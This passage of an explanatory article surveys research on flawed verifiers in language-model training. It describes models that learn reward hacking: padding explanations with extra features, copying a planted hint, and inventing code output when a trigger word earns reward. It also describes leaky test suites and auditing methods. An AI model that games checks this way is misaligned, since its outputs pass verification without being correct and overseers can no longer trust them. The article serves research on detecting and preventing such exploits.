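The researchers repeated the experiments with different software and hardware, and partly with another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency check reduced quality in all ten repetitions, clearly in seven, and the model padded its explanations every time. But the loss of quality was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The factors the researchers tested, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, did not explain the smaller loss. Optimistic verifiers again did more harm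 per unit of selection error, by a factor of 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5).

Reinforcement learning under the sufficiency check did more damage to a better starting model. The loss was 0.087 when Phi-3.5-mini had more preparation beforehand, compared with 0.017, which could be chance, when it had less.

On the study's 14 public access policies, the exact reward itself looks less reliable. A model that had learned to pad on the artificial policies kept padding on five of the public ones, yet it had the highest average F1 of all the models tested (0.779). The differences between models were within the margin of error. Real policies often have few features, so padding lowers F1 only slightly. If a request has three features and two matter, citing all three gives an F1 of 0.8, while citing only one of the two gives 0.67. The researchers treat the padding as damage that the average hides, but one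 could equally say that F1 does not quite capture what people want from an explanation.

Training directly on the public policies taught the models little, because the reasons for most decisions involved only one or two features and the untrained model already scored 0.759. The evidence about damage therefore comes from artificial policies and from models with about 4 billion parameters. The method also needs rules that a computer can analyse completely, which excludes most of the tasks where people worry about a verifier's quality. Even the "exact" reward relies on a program that recognises which features a text mentions, and a model might learn to exploit that program too.

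### Closing the padding exploit

The researchers recommend adding a precision term to any reward for sufficiency or recall. They did not test a restriction on the output, but a schema with room for only three feature names would make it impossible to cite eight. Three names are enough to give a minimal reason for any blocked request, because no GlassGate rule has more than three conditions.

A three-feature limit would still allow some padding. If only one feature matters, citing it along with two others gives an F1 of 0.5 and a full sufficiency score. The limit would also exclude some correct answers, because explaining why the policy allowed a request means showing that none of the rules applied, which can take more than three features.

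### Why the training record cannot settle the matter

The access-policy researchers could see the damage because they had the exact reward. Without it, the training record cannot reveal errors that the verifier accepted. Moya and colleagues also proved that no method using only this record can guarantee to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct answers rarer, because the answers it suppresses could be the correct ones.

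Their theory also describes when exploits spread. In the simplest case, a model can give one correct answer, one exploit or one answer that the verifier rejects, and training adjusts a separate number for each. Training raises the number for each accepted answer at a rate proportional to that answer's current probability. If the correct answer starts at 10% and the exploit at 1%, the correct answer's number initially rises ten times as fast, and the exploit's share of accepted answers shrinks. If the starting probabilities are swapped, the exploit takes over. Real models share their weights across all answers, so this example only illustrates the effect and doesn't forecast their behavior.

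Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited accepted answers for correctness and used the results to steer training away from the errors. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

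### Leaky test suites that did little harm

Accepted errors do not always spread. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. The reward came from either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred extra tests per task. Zhang fixed the main predictions and analyses before running the experiment.

The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. But on tasks the models had not trained on, the model trained with the extra tests was ahead by only 0.20 points, and Zhang could rule out a gap above 0.75. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed stable. The untrained model already wrote most of the same wrong programs, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones.

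Two other small models gave similar overall results. These were the two that showed no growth over 800 steps, although the test could have missed a modest increase in one of them. Larger models and longer programs could behave differently.

The contrast with the digit task probably depends on whether one trick works on every problem. Listing the eastbound trains does, and so does copying the hint, but a program that passes three weak tests for one task usually doesn't help with the next.

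### When a noisy verifier is tolerable

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model of training with random verifier errors, accuracy improves as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and falls if it accepts wrong answers more often. For example, if a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a correct answer earns 0.5 more on average than a wrong one, instead of the 1 more it would earn from a perfect verifier.

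Experiments partly support the theory. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best score in a run was 0.892 when the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates were both 5%, and 0.869 when both were 30%. Each figure comes from a single run. But Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning.

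An error that the model can trigger is a different problem. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers, using a verifier with planted errors. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word but still did most of the arithmetic correctly, and accuracy levelled off early. When the trigger was "python", accuracy collapsed, as mentioned earlier, because the model wrote code and invented the code's output.

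In another test, the verifier accepted answers that were somewhat too high or too low. When it accepted errors on only one side, it let through half the range of wrong answers, but the results were worse, apparently because training pushed the model steadily in one direction. Wrongly rejecting answers was much less harmful. A verifier that rejected every answer in English delayed learning until one model switched to Chinese.

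Using an accurate verifier for one step in ten was enough for accuracy to recover where it had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it for one step in two.

All these results concern training, where random errors partly cancel out over many updates. In best-of-N, a candidate can win on one randomly high score. Scoring the finalists again would catch most random errors, as with the probabilistic programs, but it would not catch a padded explanation.

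### Estimating selection error before a search

Estimating selection error requires a set of answers, a trusted way to tell which of two is better, and the verifier's scores. If a verifier ranks 40 of 200 independent pairs wrongly, its selection error is about 20%, give or take 6 percentage points.

The trusted comparison is harder to get. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* uses a stricter verifier as a substitute for the truth. Zhang used the extra tests in the same way, and could predict quite well which tasks would leak reward from 16 of the untrained model's programs per task (the rank correlation was 0.80). However, when Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, only about 48% were actually wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty.

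*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests verifiers by rewriting a correct mathematical answer in ways that are known to keep or change its meaning. The right verdict is therefore known in advance, and errors can be identified without a second verifier. One verifier accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Its tolerance grew with the size of the number, so an audit with small numbers would have missed the error.

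The result also depends on which answers the audit includes. Without the padded explanation, the sufficiency check would have ranked every pair in the four-answer example correctly. The researchers caught the problem because they thought to include one.

Even a low selection error can be misleading for a long search. Suppose 0.5% of answers are exploits, which are worse than every honest answer but score highest, and the verifier ranks the honest answers correctly. Only about 1% of random pairs contain exactly one exploit, so the selection error is about 1%, lower than that of any weakened verifier in the study. Yet best-of-N with 1,000 answers almost always returns an exploit, as calculated earlier. It is therefore safer to check the winners of a short trial search as well as random pairs.

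The audit may also need repeating as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.
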